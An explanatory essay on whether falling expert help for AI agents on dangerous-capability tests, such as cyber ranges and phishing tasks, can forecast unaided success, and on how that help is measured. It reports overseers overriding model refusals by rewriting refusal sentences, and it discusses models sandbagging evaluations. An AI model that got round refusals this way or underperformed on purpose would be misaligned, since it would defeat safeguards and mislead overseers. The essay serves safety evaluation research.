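# Human-assisted agent performance as an early warning of autonomous dangerous capability

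## Expert help in tests of dangerous capability, and the early-warning claim

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could lead to severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network, helping to plan a biological attack or installing copies of itself on new machines. In many of these tests the model runs as an agent, which means that a program lets it use tools and act over many steps. Usually the evaluator leaves the agent alone and records whether it finishes the task. In a human-assisted run, an expert may help with the task, and the evaluator records how much help the agent needed. Some researchers hope to track that amount across successive models as an early warning. They reason that if each new model needs less help than the last, a later one may need none.

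### Why developers test for abilities they hope not to find

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes tests of dangerous capability as a way to find out what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it has said stronger safeguards are necessary, and uses evaluations to judge whether a model is near or past one. Testing the harmful act itself is often unethical or too expensive, so evaluators choose proxy tasks that require similar abilities. One common proxy for hacking is the cyber range, a simulated network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an agent such a network and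 a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and lets it work autonomously over many steps.

Safeguards can be expensive and can get in the way of useful work, so a developer has a reason to show that a model does not need them yet. One way is to argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability. This argument from inability is a form of safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. It is hard to make well. As Clymer and colleagues note in *Safety Cases* (2024), a developer can easily show that a model has an ability by demonstrating it on proxy tasks. Failure on the same tasks is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. For failure to count, according to *Declare and Justify* (2024), success on the proxy must be necessary for success at the real task, with no unforeseen route around it. The evaluator must also have done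 enough elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or training, because a capable model can otherwise look incapable.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that two of the models it covers could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI placed both models below its highest risk level for cybersecurity. Barnes, the head of the evaluation group ARC Evals, described tests of GPT-4 and Claude similarly in 2023, saying that the models managed several components of a dangerous activity but not the whole. An agent fails such a test whether it is one step short of completing the activity or ten, and measuring how much help it needs is an attempt to distinguish these cases.

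### What a person may do during a run

A person is often present even when the agent gets no help, and the tests by ARC Evals (now METR) are a good record of what that person does. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave each of them twelve tasks, for 48 runs in all. The easiest task was to search a filesystem for a password. One of the hardest was to get a university student's login details with a phishing email, with a volunteer as the target. Human overseers watched the agents and generally did not help them.

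According to ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work*, a person approved every action during web browsing, but routine steps elsewhere sometimes ran several at a time. Overseers also stepped in, usually for one of three reasons.

- They simulated results that would have been unsafe to produce for real. In the phishing task they redirected any phishing emails to their own addresses and decided how to respond by following the task's written instructions.
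- They overrode refusals. Both models' developers had trained them to decline unethical requests, and in the phishing run the agent refused ten times, about 6% of its actions. The overseer would replace a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model carry on from there.
- They repaired tools. In one run a fault in the browsing program stopped the agent from typing into a page element outside the visible window, and the overseer scrolled the page so that the typing would work.

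Only one act in the 48 runs fell outside these categories, when an overseer ended a browsing session that had hit a CAPTCHA. The agent then tried other approaches but still failed. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues thought they were far from being able to survive and spread on their own, but warned that the tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models.

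In its 2024 guidelines for elicitation, METR gave a general reason why an overseer may override a refusal but not correct a wrong idea. It divided the causes of failure according to how easily a developer, or a thief with the model's weights, could remove them. Spurious failures have little to do with underlying ability, and a bug fix or a small amount of training would eliminate them on nearly every task. Examples include refusals and a program that accidentally cuts off the task instructions. The evaluator may patch such a failure by hand and let the run continue, fix the cause and run the task again, or count the run as a success. Real failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a tricky technical concept or losing track of information from earlier in the run, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to remove these beforehand on a separate set of practice tasks, but any that remain in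 the test count as failures.

METR puts tradeoffs between the two. These are problems that are easy to fix for one task, but the fix may cause problems on other tasks. For example, a browsing tool may be unable to read one particular website. The evaluator may patch such a problem during the test, or work on it beforehand and leave any remaining failures uncorrected.

For human-assisted runs, the useful part of these guidelines is METR's test for spurious failures of disposition, such as refusing or habitually giving up early. An attentive person who can follow complex instructions, but has no expertise in the field or special knowledge of the task, should be able to spot and correct such a failure. If the agent fails because it lacks a fact or hint specific to one task, the failure is real. METR calls the guidelines informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the categories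 behave as described. They still draw a workable line between maintaining the test, which covers anything a competent bystander could correct, and helping the agent, which covers corrections that take an expert.

Four things that a person can do fall on the side of help, and all of them count.

- Give a hint. OpenAI, in the 2025 system card for its models o3 and o4-mini, ran each cyber range in three ways: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan of how to reach the goal, and with part of the code that solves it. The rough plan is the hint.
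- Choose among the agent's proposals. Google DeepMind introduced a method called expert best-of-N in 2024. As *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating* (2024) describes it, the model proposes N possible next actions and an expert picks the first one that should make progress.
- Break the task into parts. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, imagine a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI. The user decides to search the web first, then to read reports, then to download datasets, and the agent assists with each piece.
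- Do a step. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, a security researcher working with a model on the institute's own systems pursued the most promising leads by hand while the model went on listing others.

Approving, simulating, repairing and overriding can be left out of the count only if they give the agent no information about the task, and it is easy to give some by accident. The AISI researcher also reviewed and approved each action before it ran. An approver who correctly rejects a bad command gives the agent a hint by revealing that the command was bad. An overseer who plays the victim of a phishing email can make the task easier by playing a gullible one. Kinniment and colleagues guarded against such leaks where they could, by using replacements for refusals that followed a formula and never contained anything about the task.

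Some human input does not indicate a weakness in the agent. An agent cannot guess a password that only its user knows, so the scoring rules in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) do not penalize an agent when the user supplies an essential unknown value. They lower its score when the user corrects the order of steps or redirects it from a wrong path. An agent may also obtain help for itself. METR's protocol for testing autonomous capability treats an agent that hires people or manipulates them into doing part of the work as acting autonomously, since it could do the same outside the laboratory.

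Needed help is the least expert help with which the agent completes the task, measured in a stated unit. The unit might be the number of interventions (occasions on which the expert helps) or a score for the information in the expert's choices. If the expert steps in too soon, the record includes help that the agent could have done without. Feng and colleagues propose a procedure that works toward the minimum. The agent first attempts the task alone. If it misses a set score, the user may approve or reject its actions in the next round, then give advice, and so on toward full control, until the agent reaches the score. Starting with no help can take five rounds, so an evaluator may instead start at a guessed level of help and move up or down.

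They also caution that autonomy is partly a design decision, since even a very capable agent can be instructed to consult its user before every action. Their evaluation measures how much involvement an agent requests, which may differ from how much it needs, because an agent may repeatedly ask permission for steps it can handle alone or fail to ask when it needs help.

### The claim itself

The early-warning claim is that if newer models need less help than earlier ones with a dangerous task that no model has yet completed unaided, this is evidence that a later model will complete it unaided, and that the evidence comes early enough for developers to put safeguards in place first.

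Unaided success means the agent completes the whole task with no task-specific help from a person. Suppose three successive models need twelve, seven and three interventions to carry out the same attack on the same test network. According to the early-warning claim, the developer should expect after the third result that some later model will need none, and still has time to prepare for it. This requires the need for help to fall gradually, rather than from twelve interventions to zero in one release. Later models must also learn to supply what the expert still provided in the last three interventions. The lead time between the warning and the first unaided success must be longer than the time needed to build safeguards. Finally, the three counts must be comparable, which they would not be if a better expert helped the third model.

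The early-warning claim is different from the claim that a human and an AI working together are already dangerous, though people often confuse the two. Feng and colleagues illustrate the present danger by comparing an agent that earns money entirely on its own with one that does so only after its user clicks to approve. A safety framework built around full autonomy might rate the second agent as safer, though in practice the risks are similar. This argument is about today's model and its user, so it would hold even if no future model could manage without the click. Likewise, the early-warning claim could be true even where the team poses no threat, for instance because the only people able to give the help are experts who have no wish to attack anyone.

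Another related claim is that a model raises what a novice can do, which evaluators call uplift. In a human uplift trial, as Shah and colleagues describe it, the model helps a person through a difficult or dangerous task, and the evaluator measures what the person achieves. In a human-assisted run, a person helps the agent, and the evaluator measures the agent's performance. A model could give a beginner excellent advice about laboratory work and still be a poor agent. METR's protocol covers only systems that accomplish harmful tasks end to end without humans as the bottleneck, and it leaves risks from advice to other tests.

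### Who has argued for it, and who doubts it

The most explicit statement of the claim comes from *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk by Phuong (2024), a Google DeepMind researcher. Phuong asked how to estimate, after a model fails an evaluation, when a model will pass it. The talk offered three ways to measure partial progress: divide the task into smaller subtasks, have a human choose the best of several options, or, as a last resort, measure the probability the model assigns to a human's demonstration of the solution. Together these would give the number of bits of assistance that an AI needs. Phuong hoped that this number would change fairly continuously, unlike a pass or a fail, and that evaluators could plot it over time to predict the "time to trigger". The trigger is the test result at which the company has committed to act, and it is meant to come some time before the ability becomes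 dangerous.

The DeepMind method behind the talk needs a more modest premise. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating* summarizes it as the idea that the closer a model is to solving a task, the less help it should need. The method uses the amount of help to estimate the same model's current chance of succeeding alone. Drawing a conclusion about the next model requires the further assumption that models keep moving in the same direction, which Phuong adds.

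METR also wanted to forecast dangerous capability, but with a different measure. Its protocol calls for a continuous and "evenly-spaced" measure, so that developers can extrapolate it, state a safety buffer in its units and see how close they are to needing safeguards. The measure it proposes varies the length of the tasks rather than the amount of help. Tasks are grouped into levels, each covering work that takes a skilled person four times as long as the level below, and the agent's success rates across the levels add up to a single score. In one of METR's examples, an agent scores 1.7 hours if it completes nearly all tasks of a few minutes, half of those lasting one to four hours and a tenth of day-long ones. This supports gradual warning signs in general, but doesn't endorse expert help as the thing to measure. The same is true of Shah and colleagues, who want evaluations to capture gradual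 improvement and give the example of milestones, the intermediate goals that mark progress through a task.

Feng and colleagues come closer to the early-warning claim. They argue that evaluations aimed at early warning signs should examine how autonomously an agent can complete a task, whereas company frameworks tend to record success or failure. They do not predict unaided success from a decline in the help an agent needs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent tests, finds that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, the practice Feng and colleagues criticise. OpenAI said it ran its cyber ranges in three configurations to examine how much help the model needs, but it made no forecast from this measurement. In the same system card, it made a forecast of sorts about biology, writing that the models' ability to help experts plan the reproduction of a known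 biological threat "may provide a leading indicator of future developments". That remark concerns uplift, because the models are helping the experts.

Some of the pressure to test assisted agents came from outside the laboratories. In *ARC Evals new report*, the forum discussion that followed the 2023 tests, a critic took a task that the ARC agents had failed, counting the dogs in an image, and gave it to ChatGPT with no feedback except the error messages from running its script. It produced reasonable counts. The critic argued that tests should focus on whether any agent could ever do the task, given a reasonable number of tries and some assistance, and that they should also cover combinations of model and human. An engineer might use a model to improve that same model, and this would matter even if the model hadn't done every step itself. This is mostly an argument that a human and a model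 working together can be dangerous, but testing it requires human-assisted runs, and their results would also be relevant to the early-warning claim.

The main published doubt about measurement comes from *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating*, which reports that scores from expert best-of-N did not track how often agents succeeded alone, and advises against using them for critical decisions. This is a strong objection to reading a single score as a probability, but a weaker one to tracking how the score for one task changes across models. The early-warning claim needs only the latter, though a score so loosely related to success is a weak basis for a trend. *Declare and Justify* raises a separate problem, that an AI system may reach a dangerous result by a route no human would take. If so, an expert who steers an agent along the human route could record that the model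 needed a lot of help when it would have succeeded alone by another route.

ARC Evals replied to its forum critic that solving pieces of a task is often quite different from solving the whole task autonomously. Earlier versions of its method had let people fix things that seemed small or inconsequential. When it stopped allowing this, agents came quite close to finishing but failed on "very small things". A supporter of the early-warning claim can take this as proof that pass-or-fail scoring discards the information a forecaster wants. But it also means that an agent can need almost no help and still keep failing, and a forecaster can't tell from the size of the last obstacle whether the next model will overcome it or only one three models later.

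## How needed help is measured, and what the number means

Phuong planned to plot how much help an agent needs over time, which requires a unit of help. Evaluators have measured help by counting interventions, timing the expert, revealing part of the solution beforehand and scoring the expert's choices in bits. A unit is useful for early warning if a lower value for a newer model on the same task means that the model can do more of the task itself. However, all of these measures can also fall for other reasons.

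### Interventions and minutes

Interventions are easy to count, but some give much more help than others. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent in a simulator buys parts and has them made into lamps. The agent averaged 1.0 lamps per trial without help and 9.2 with a single hint at the start. The hint covered where to buy parts, who could wire them and which stands worked well. The advice about stands mattered most, because the unaided agent had rejected folding stands after comparing their price with the price of an electrical part instead of with its budget. An evaluator counting hints would record one for this agent and one for an agent that needed only the name of a shop.

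Human interventions also differ in kind. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), people who had worked with agents recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. A human intervention got 76% of the tasks moving again. The person added context or clarified the requirements in 35.2% of the tasks, diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7%, and took over the work in only 0.7%. A diagnosis usually means that the agent lacked some ability, but a clarification may only mean that the instructions were poor. An evaluator who rewrites those instructions for the next model will record fewer interventions even if that model is no better.

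The count can also rise as agents improve. Suppose an old agent makes no progress on an attack, so the expert takes over once and does nearly all of it. A newer agent does most of the attack itself but needs five small corrections, so the count rises from one to five. Expert minutes would probably show the improvement, but they depend on how fast the expert works and on whether they include reading time. An expert may spend twenty minutes finding a mistake in a long record of the agent's actions and one minute correcting it.

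*ProSoftArena* (2026), a set of tests in professional software, records both the number of interventions and the seconds of human operation. It also shows that an agent can request less help than it needs. On one group of tasks in a code editor, the model Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 6.7% of the time alone and 66.7% when a person could take over at will. When the agents had to ask for help, the gains were small because they rarely asked.

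Fewer interventions or fewer minutes of help are evidence of growing ability only if the evaluator applies the same rules to every model. They have to decide beforehand who may start an intervention, what a single intervention may include, and when time is counted.

### Information given in advance

Evaluators can also decide on the help before the run starts. OpenAI did this in three coarse steps, giving its models a goal, then a rough plan, then part of the code. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) defines a much finer scale. A small model receives the first n tokens (words or pieces of words) of a stronger model's answer and then writes its own. The minimum hint size is the smallest n at which the small model's answer reaches a set quality. This is nearly the definition of needed help, measured in tokens.

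Hints of this kind are the same for every model, and no expert has to make judgements during the run. But the evaluator must already have a solution to take them from, and they may be of little help to an agent following a different route. The evaluator can also start the agent from a prepared state partway through the task. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) caution in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that such a state may not represent the ones an agent reaches by itself.

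Longer hints are not reliably better. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model received more and more pieces of a worked chain of reasoning. Success with some number of pieces guaranteed success with one more on only 25–32% of problems. On the rest, an extra piece sometimes distracted the model, and a few pivotal steps mattered much more than the total length. A model might succeed with three pieces, fail with four and succeed again with nine. Its minimum is three, but another run could easily give nine. If one model scores nine and its successor three, the difference may be due to chance. Repeating the runs, and requiring success at a set rate instead of once, would reduce this problem.

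### Expert best-of-N, step by step

Google DeepMind's method measures how much help the expert gives with each choice. It is a fallback for parts of a task that the agent fails in ordinary runs. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

1. When the agent has to act, the model generates N possible next actions.
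2. The evaluator sorts them by the probability that the model assigns to each one as a whole, with the most probable first.
3. The expert reads down the list and picks the first action that should make progress.
4. The agent carries out that action, and the evaluator notes its position in the list, i, and charges log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.
5. The process repeats until the agent completes the task or the run fails. The evaluator adds up the bits and reads the total as a success probability, 2 to the power of minus the total.

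Choosing the first action on the list takes 1 bit, the second 2.6, the third 3.6 and the tenth 6.8. In information theory, picking out an item that had probability p takes −log₂(p) bits, so less likely choices take more bits. The method gives the i-th action a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over an endless list these probabilities add up to 1, but other formulas would also meet that requirement. Halving the probability at every position, for example, would make the tenth action take 10 bits instead of 6.8, so the score depends partly on a convention.

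If the expert picks the first, third, first and second action in a four-step task, the help needed is 1 + 3.6 + 1 + 2.6, or about 8.2 bits. The agent's estimated chance of succeeding alone is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6, or 1 in 288.

The expert in this method can only choose among the N actions, so if none of them is good, the run may fail. A failed run has an estimated probability of zero, which corresponds to an infinite number of bits, so Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out of their averages. This can distort comparisons between models. If a weak model completes only one of three assisted runs, its score comes from that run alone. A better model that completes all three can get a worse average, because its average includes the difficult runs.

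### What happened when researchers checked the score

The doubt about expert best-of-N mentioned earlier comes from an experiment by Højmark and colleagues. They chose ten harmless tasks, such as debugging a script, solving puzzles hidden in a series of folders and analysing a table of food sales. An agent built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o attempted each task 100 times alone, which gave a good estimate of its success rate. An expert then guided it through three runs per task. The two published accounts of the experiment differ on whether the model proposed ten or sixteen actions at each step.

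| Task | Correct final answer, unaided | Estimate from expert bits | Expert completion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a script twice | 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Marathon pace | 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.082 |
| Fibonacci square | 0.29 | 0.017 | 0.366 |
| Debug a program | 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.298 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 0.48 | 0.017 | 0.364 |
| Collatz sequence | 0.76 | 0.138 | 0.648 |
| Scavenger hunt | 0.79 | 0.004 | 0.367 |
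| Freon volume | 0.91 | 0.002 | 0.239 |
| Food sales | 0.95 | 0.055 | 0.696 |
| Double a number repeatedly | 0.96 | 0.004 | 0.984 |

The expert-bits estimate was too low on every task, and it ranked the tasks badly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true success rates was about 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The estimate for the script task, which the agent almost always failed, was twice the estimate for the doubling task, which it almost always completed.

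In the doubling task, the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on, through eight milestones. If the expert takes the first proposal at each of eight steps, the total is 8 bits and the estimate is 1 in 256, or 0.004. This matches the figure in the table, so the low score probably does not reflect any difficulty in the task. When almost any action would make progress, the factor for that step should be close to 1, but expert best-of-N never gives a step a factor above 1/2.

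Højmark and colleagues used this flaw to prove that no general conversion from bits to success rates can exist. Suppose an easy task requires 3 bits of help and the agent completes it 90% of the time, while a hard one requires 12 bits and the agent completes it 1% of the time. Adding nine trivial steps to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds 1 bit per step but hardly changes the success rate. Both tasks now require 12 bits, so a formula based only on bits must give them the same success rate, and it will be wrong about at least one. Changing how many bits each kind of help counts for would reduce the problem, but Højmark and colleagues doubted that this could eliminate it.

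The same researchers also proposed a replacement, the expert completion ratio. At each step, the expert counts how many of the proposals would make progress, then continues from the best one. If eight out of ten would help at one step and five out of ten at the next, the estimated chance of passing both is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. A trivial step now barely lowers the estimate, because nearly every proposal would make progress. On the ten tasks, the rank correlation with the true rates rises to about 0.77, although the estimate for the freon task was still 0.239 against a true rate of 0.91.

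The ratio depends on two assumptions. The first is that an action the expert rejects would never have led to success. This makes the estimate too low when agents can notice and undo their own mistakes, which they do more often as they improve. The second is that all the actions the expert accepts leave the agent equally likely to succeed. The run continues only from the best of them, so later steps may look easier than they would be for an agent working alone, which makes the estimate too high. As a model improves, the first error could grow while the second stays the same.

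### Reading the trend instead of the level

The proof compares different tasks, but the early-warning claim depends only on the trend on one task. Expert bits could therefore still be useful if they fall reliably as agents get closer to succeeding at it unaided.

Suppose three successive models attack the same test network in 30 steps each, needing 70, 52 and 38 bits of help. The third model could reach its total if the expert took the first proposal at 25 steps and the second at the other five. Read as a probability, 38 bits is less than one in 270 billion, which is not useful to the developer. But 30 of those bits are the minimum of one per step. Above that minimum, the three models needed 40, 22 and 8 bits, and this decline may be a real sign that the expert has less and less to add.

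The evaluator should subtract the number of steps from each run's score. Every step adds at least one to the score, and a newer model may put five commands into one script and so add that minimum once instead of five times. Even a score of zero after the subtraction would not guarantee unaided success. It means that the top-ranked action was good enough at every step, but an agent working alone generates only one action, which may not be the top-ranked one. Ranking actions by probability also tends to place long ones below short ones, because an action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A new model's score can therefore rise just because it writes longer actions.

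Højmark and colleagues gave each task to only one model, so their data cannot show whether a better model reliably needs fewer bits of help on the same task.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether a trend in help can forecast unaided success. They tested families of models, from small to large, on difficult questions in mathematics and other subjects, revealing anything from none to all of a worked solution. Without help, the smaller models scored near zero, so their scores showed no trend to extrapolate. With partial solutions, average scores rose smoothly with both the share revealed and the size of the model. For any chosen score, each tenfold increase in scale reduced the hint a model needed by about the same amount.

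A single curve, fitted to the smaller models' scores at every level of help, predicted the largest model's unaided performance with a median error of 4.3 percentage points. The median error was 21 points when the forecast used only unaided scores. In one case, the forecast from unaided scores was based on two models that scored near zero, and it predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%. The forecast that included scores with hints was off by 3 points.

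This is good evidence that the amount of help a model needs can indicate later unaided success before unaided scores do. It is weaker evidence about dangerous tasks. The models answered single questions rather than acting as agents, and van Adrichem and colleagues left agent tasks and safety tests to future work. The models also came from the same families, while successive leading models can differ in much more than scale. The smooth curves are averages over many questions, but a developer may have only a few cyber ranges, and results on a single task can change with hints as erratically as they did on the problems in *Hint Tuning*.

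Help can also be measured in bits without counting every answer as at least one bit. In *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026), models try to work out the central idea of a research paper they have not seen. The model asks multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A guide, which is another language model that knows the paper, selects the answer. If the model gave that answer probability p, it counts as −log₂(p) bits of help. An answer the model considered 99% likely counts as about 0.014 bits, so even a hundred such answers add up to less than 2 bits.

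Unlike expert best-of-N, this measure gives a lower bound on the model's chance of succeeding unaided. When the model works alone, it picks answers at random according to its own stated probabilities. If a guided run needed K bits of help, the model has a 2⁻ᴷ chance of making the same choices unaided, and its chance of success may be higher because other choices may lead to the same idea. With several guided runs, the average of their 2⁻ᴷ values is still a valid lower bound. A low number of bits therefore proves that unaided success is fairly likely, but a high number doesn't prove that it is unlikely. The best single model needed a median of 69.9 bits, which guarantees a chance of only about one in 10²¹. As Wen and colleagues point out, that is the chance of reaching one particular idea, and a model may well produce other good ones.

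On a fixed set of 40 papers, the median help needed fell from 100.6 bits for the model GLM 5.2 to 53.4 for GLM 5.3. Both share the same initial training, so the later stages of training account for the difference. The score clearly responds to a better model, but a drop of nearly half in one update leaves few points for estimating a trend. Wen and colleagues also ran one model twice with the same set-up. The medians were close, at 45.0 and 46.4 bits, but the help needed on individual papers was only moderately correlated between the two runs. For a forecaster with a single task, this is a reason not to infer much from one assisted run, or even three.

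### What moves the reading while ability stays the same

In *From Tasks to Turns* (2026), language models simulated human helpers, some in the style of an expert and others in the style of an ordinary user. On command-line tasks, the quality of the result was 81.0% with expert-style guidance and 70.7% with ordinary-user guidance. On another set of tasks, it was 100% with both. On difficult tasks, a change of expert could therefore lower needed help even if the agent stayed the same.

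Limiting what the expert may do probably makes the measurement more consistent. When Wen and colleagues replaced their guide with a different model, the median only changed from 45.0 to 44.9 bits. That guide could only choose among the options offered, but it also knew the answer. In expert best-of-N, the expert is limited in the same way but has to judge which action will make progress, and experts can disagree about that.

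Research on failed runs suggests how much experts can differ about where an agent went wrong. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people independently marked the step at which an agent made its critical error. Their agreement on one benchmark was 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was 0.67 on longer runs with more code, which are more like a hacking task. Experts who agree can also be wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares such labels with the agent's own chance of success at each step. A software engineer and several language models placed most of their labels where that chance had already fallen or did not change. Only one person took part, and all the labelling happened after the runs had ended. Still, an expert who tends to notice trouble late will step in late, and repairing the damage may take more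 help than preventing it.

**Elicitation.** The program around a model affects how much of its ability appears. With an early version of the program used by Wen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 69.9 bits of help. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning between calls lowered the median to 63.7 bits, and letting it submit eight candidate ideas at once lowered it to 53.1. More reasoning effort can also make the score worse. For another model, Opus 5, raising the effort from high to maximum increased the median from 45.0 to 54.6 bits.

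The lowest score is the relevant one for judging today's risk, since anyone with access to the model might build the better program. To measure a trend, the evaluator has to rerun the older models with the new program. Otherwise the trend combines progress in models with progress in testing them, and the forecast will be wrong when one of them slows down.

A model may deliberately perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which leading models underperformed selectively when told to, and others in which some models did so as part of spontaneous scheming. Methods for detecting sandbagging remain underdeveloped. One difficulty, described in *Propensities Please* (2026), is that sandbagging means falling short of the model's true ability, which the evaluator may not know.

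In a human-assisted run, a sandbagging model could appear to need more help than it does by offering the expert only poor actions or ignoring a useful hint. If older models tried their best and a newer one does not, the measured need for help may level off or rise just as the newer model becomes able to complete the task alone. The chart would then look as if models had stopped improving.

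## Does needed help fall before unaided success arrives?

Even if an evaluator avoids all these problems and measures needed help accurately, the measurements give warning only if needed help starts to fall while agents still fail alone, and falls gradually enough for someone to notice. Simple arithmetic shows which tasks meet these conditions.

### Twelve equal steps

In a simple model, an attack has twelve steps that an agent must complete in order. The agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. When it fails a step, an expert intervenes once to correct it and the agent continues, so it needs 12 × (1 − p) interventions on average. Its chance of unaided success is p¹², because one failed step ends the run when there is no expert.

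| Chance of success at each step | Average interventions per run | Unaided success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 0.02% |
| 0.70 | 3.6 | 1.4% |
| 0.85 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.93 | 0.84 | 42% |
| 0.97 | 0.36 | 69% |

Each percentage point that a new model adds to p removes 0.12 interventions, whether p is low or high. The same point raises unaided success by about 0.24 percentage points when p is 0.70 and 8.6 when p is 0.97. As p rises, the help needed therefore falls steadily from the beginning, while unaided success rises slowly at first and then quickly.

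This makes assisted runs much more informative about weak agents. Suppose an evaluator runs each model ten times unaided and ten times assisted. A model with p = 0.50 will almost certainly fail all ten unaided runs, and a model with p = 0.70 has an 87% chance of failing them all, so the evaluator probably can't tell the two apart. In the assisted runs, the models would need an average of about 6 and 3.6 interventions per run, a gap roughly three times the typical error from chance.

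But the warning comes while the agent still needs several interventions, and a developer who waits for the average number of interventions to approach zero will miss it. When the agent needs an average of one intervention per run, it already succeeds alone 35% of the time. For a longer task with 100 equal steps, the rate is 37%. In general, an agent that needs an average of m interventions succeeds alone at a rate of roughly e⁻ᵐ.

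When the intervention count is near zero, it can also make progress look slower than it is. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how many steps an agent can complete at a given success rate. For a 50% success rate, the number of steps is ln(0.5)/ln(p). Raising p from 0.97 to 0.99 removes only about a quarter of an intervention from the twelve-step attack, but it triples the length of task that the agent completes half the time, from about 23 steps to 69.

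Real steps are unequal and depend on one another. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a looser version of the model, in which every minute of work, measured by how long a person would take, carries the same risk of failure. An agent's success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. This fitted METR's data well, but Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) showed that plotting success against task length can't reveal whether the risk within each task falls, stays constant or rises, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve in all three cases.

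Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of an agent's repeated runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Success therefore seems to depend less on luck at each step than the table implies, and more on something fixed about the agent and the task. For example, the task may contain a step the agent almost never gets right.

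### One hard step

Suppose the agent completes one of the twelve steps only 1% of the time and each of the other eleven 70% of the time, so it needs 4.3 interventions per run on average. Over several releases, its success rate on each of those eleven steps rises to 97%, and needed help falls to 1.3 interventions. A developer would see help decline by more than two thirds, as steadily as before, but unaided success would rise only from 0.02% to 0.7% because nearly every run would still fail at the hard step.

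Then a new model completes the hard step 90% of the time, perhaps because the developer trained it on runs in which an expert had guided an agent past that step. Unaided success jumps to 64%, and needed help falls from 1.3 interventions to 0.4. This drop of 0.9 interventions comes with a gain of more than 60 percentage points in unaided success, whereas the earlier drop of three came with a gain of less than one.

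The developer could make two mistakes. It could take the early decline in needed help as a sign that unaided success is near, then relax when several releases pass without it. It could also treat the last intervention as minor, when the agent's need for it is all that prevents unaided success.

The total number of interventions isn't enough to distinguish this agent from a more dangerous one. An agent that completes each of the twelve steps with probability 0.89 also needs an average of 1.3 interventions per run, but it succeeds alone 25% of the time instead of 0.7%. If failures at different steps are independent, an agent that needs an average of m interventions over n steps succeeds alone with probability at most (1 − m/n)ⁿ, which it reaches when failure is equally likely at every step. For m below one, the probability is at least 1 − m, which it reaches when all the failures happen at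 one step. If m is one or more, the probability can be as low as zero.

For the twelve-step attack, an average of 1.8 interventions is therefore consistent with any unaided success rate from zero to 14%. An average of 0.84 is consistent with rates from 16% to 42%, and an average of 0.36 with rates from 64% to 69%. The average gives a precise estimate of unaided success only when that success is already common, which is too late for a warning.

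Evaluators therefore have to record where the agent needed help as well as how much. In ten runs with the hard step still in place, the expert would intervene about thirteen times, ten of them at the same step. From that record, the developer can see that the forecast depends on one ability. The evaluator can then test that step separately and repeatedly. At a 1% success rate, the evaluator needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, but a rise from 1% to 5% or 10% would be an early warning that evaluators would miss if they looked only at the overall count. Expert bits might also show progress within the step, if a good action moves up the model's list before it reaches the top.

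Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents often failed to create accounts with web services such as email providers. If every task had required a new account, this one weakness could have hidden everything else the agents could do. The researchers therefore supplied the login details for most tasks, and chose tasks with different obstacles to avoid measurements that "would change abruptly when individual capabilities improved".

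Their phishing test also shows that a failed step doesn't always stop a run. The agent delegated the research on its target without mentioning the target's university, and got back facts about a different person with the same name. It then wrote a personalised email using those facts. If an expert had intervened at the email, the evaluator would have recorded a weakness in writing emails, when the actual weakness was in giving instructions several steps earlier. The evaluator should note where the error began, which can be difficult when experts disagree.

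The average can also hide differences between runs. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in 70% of runs, but misunderstands the goal in the rest and fails all twelve steps. It needs 3.6 interventions on average, the same as the agent in the table with a 1.4% success rate, but it succeeds alone 70% of the time. The ceiling no longer applies because the failures aren't independent. The evaluator can easily detect this by counting the assisted runs in which the expert never had to intervene, since the agent would have completed those runs alone.

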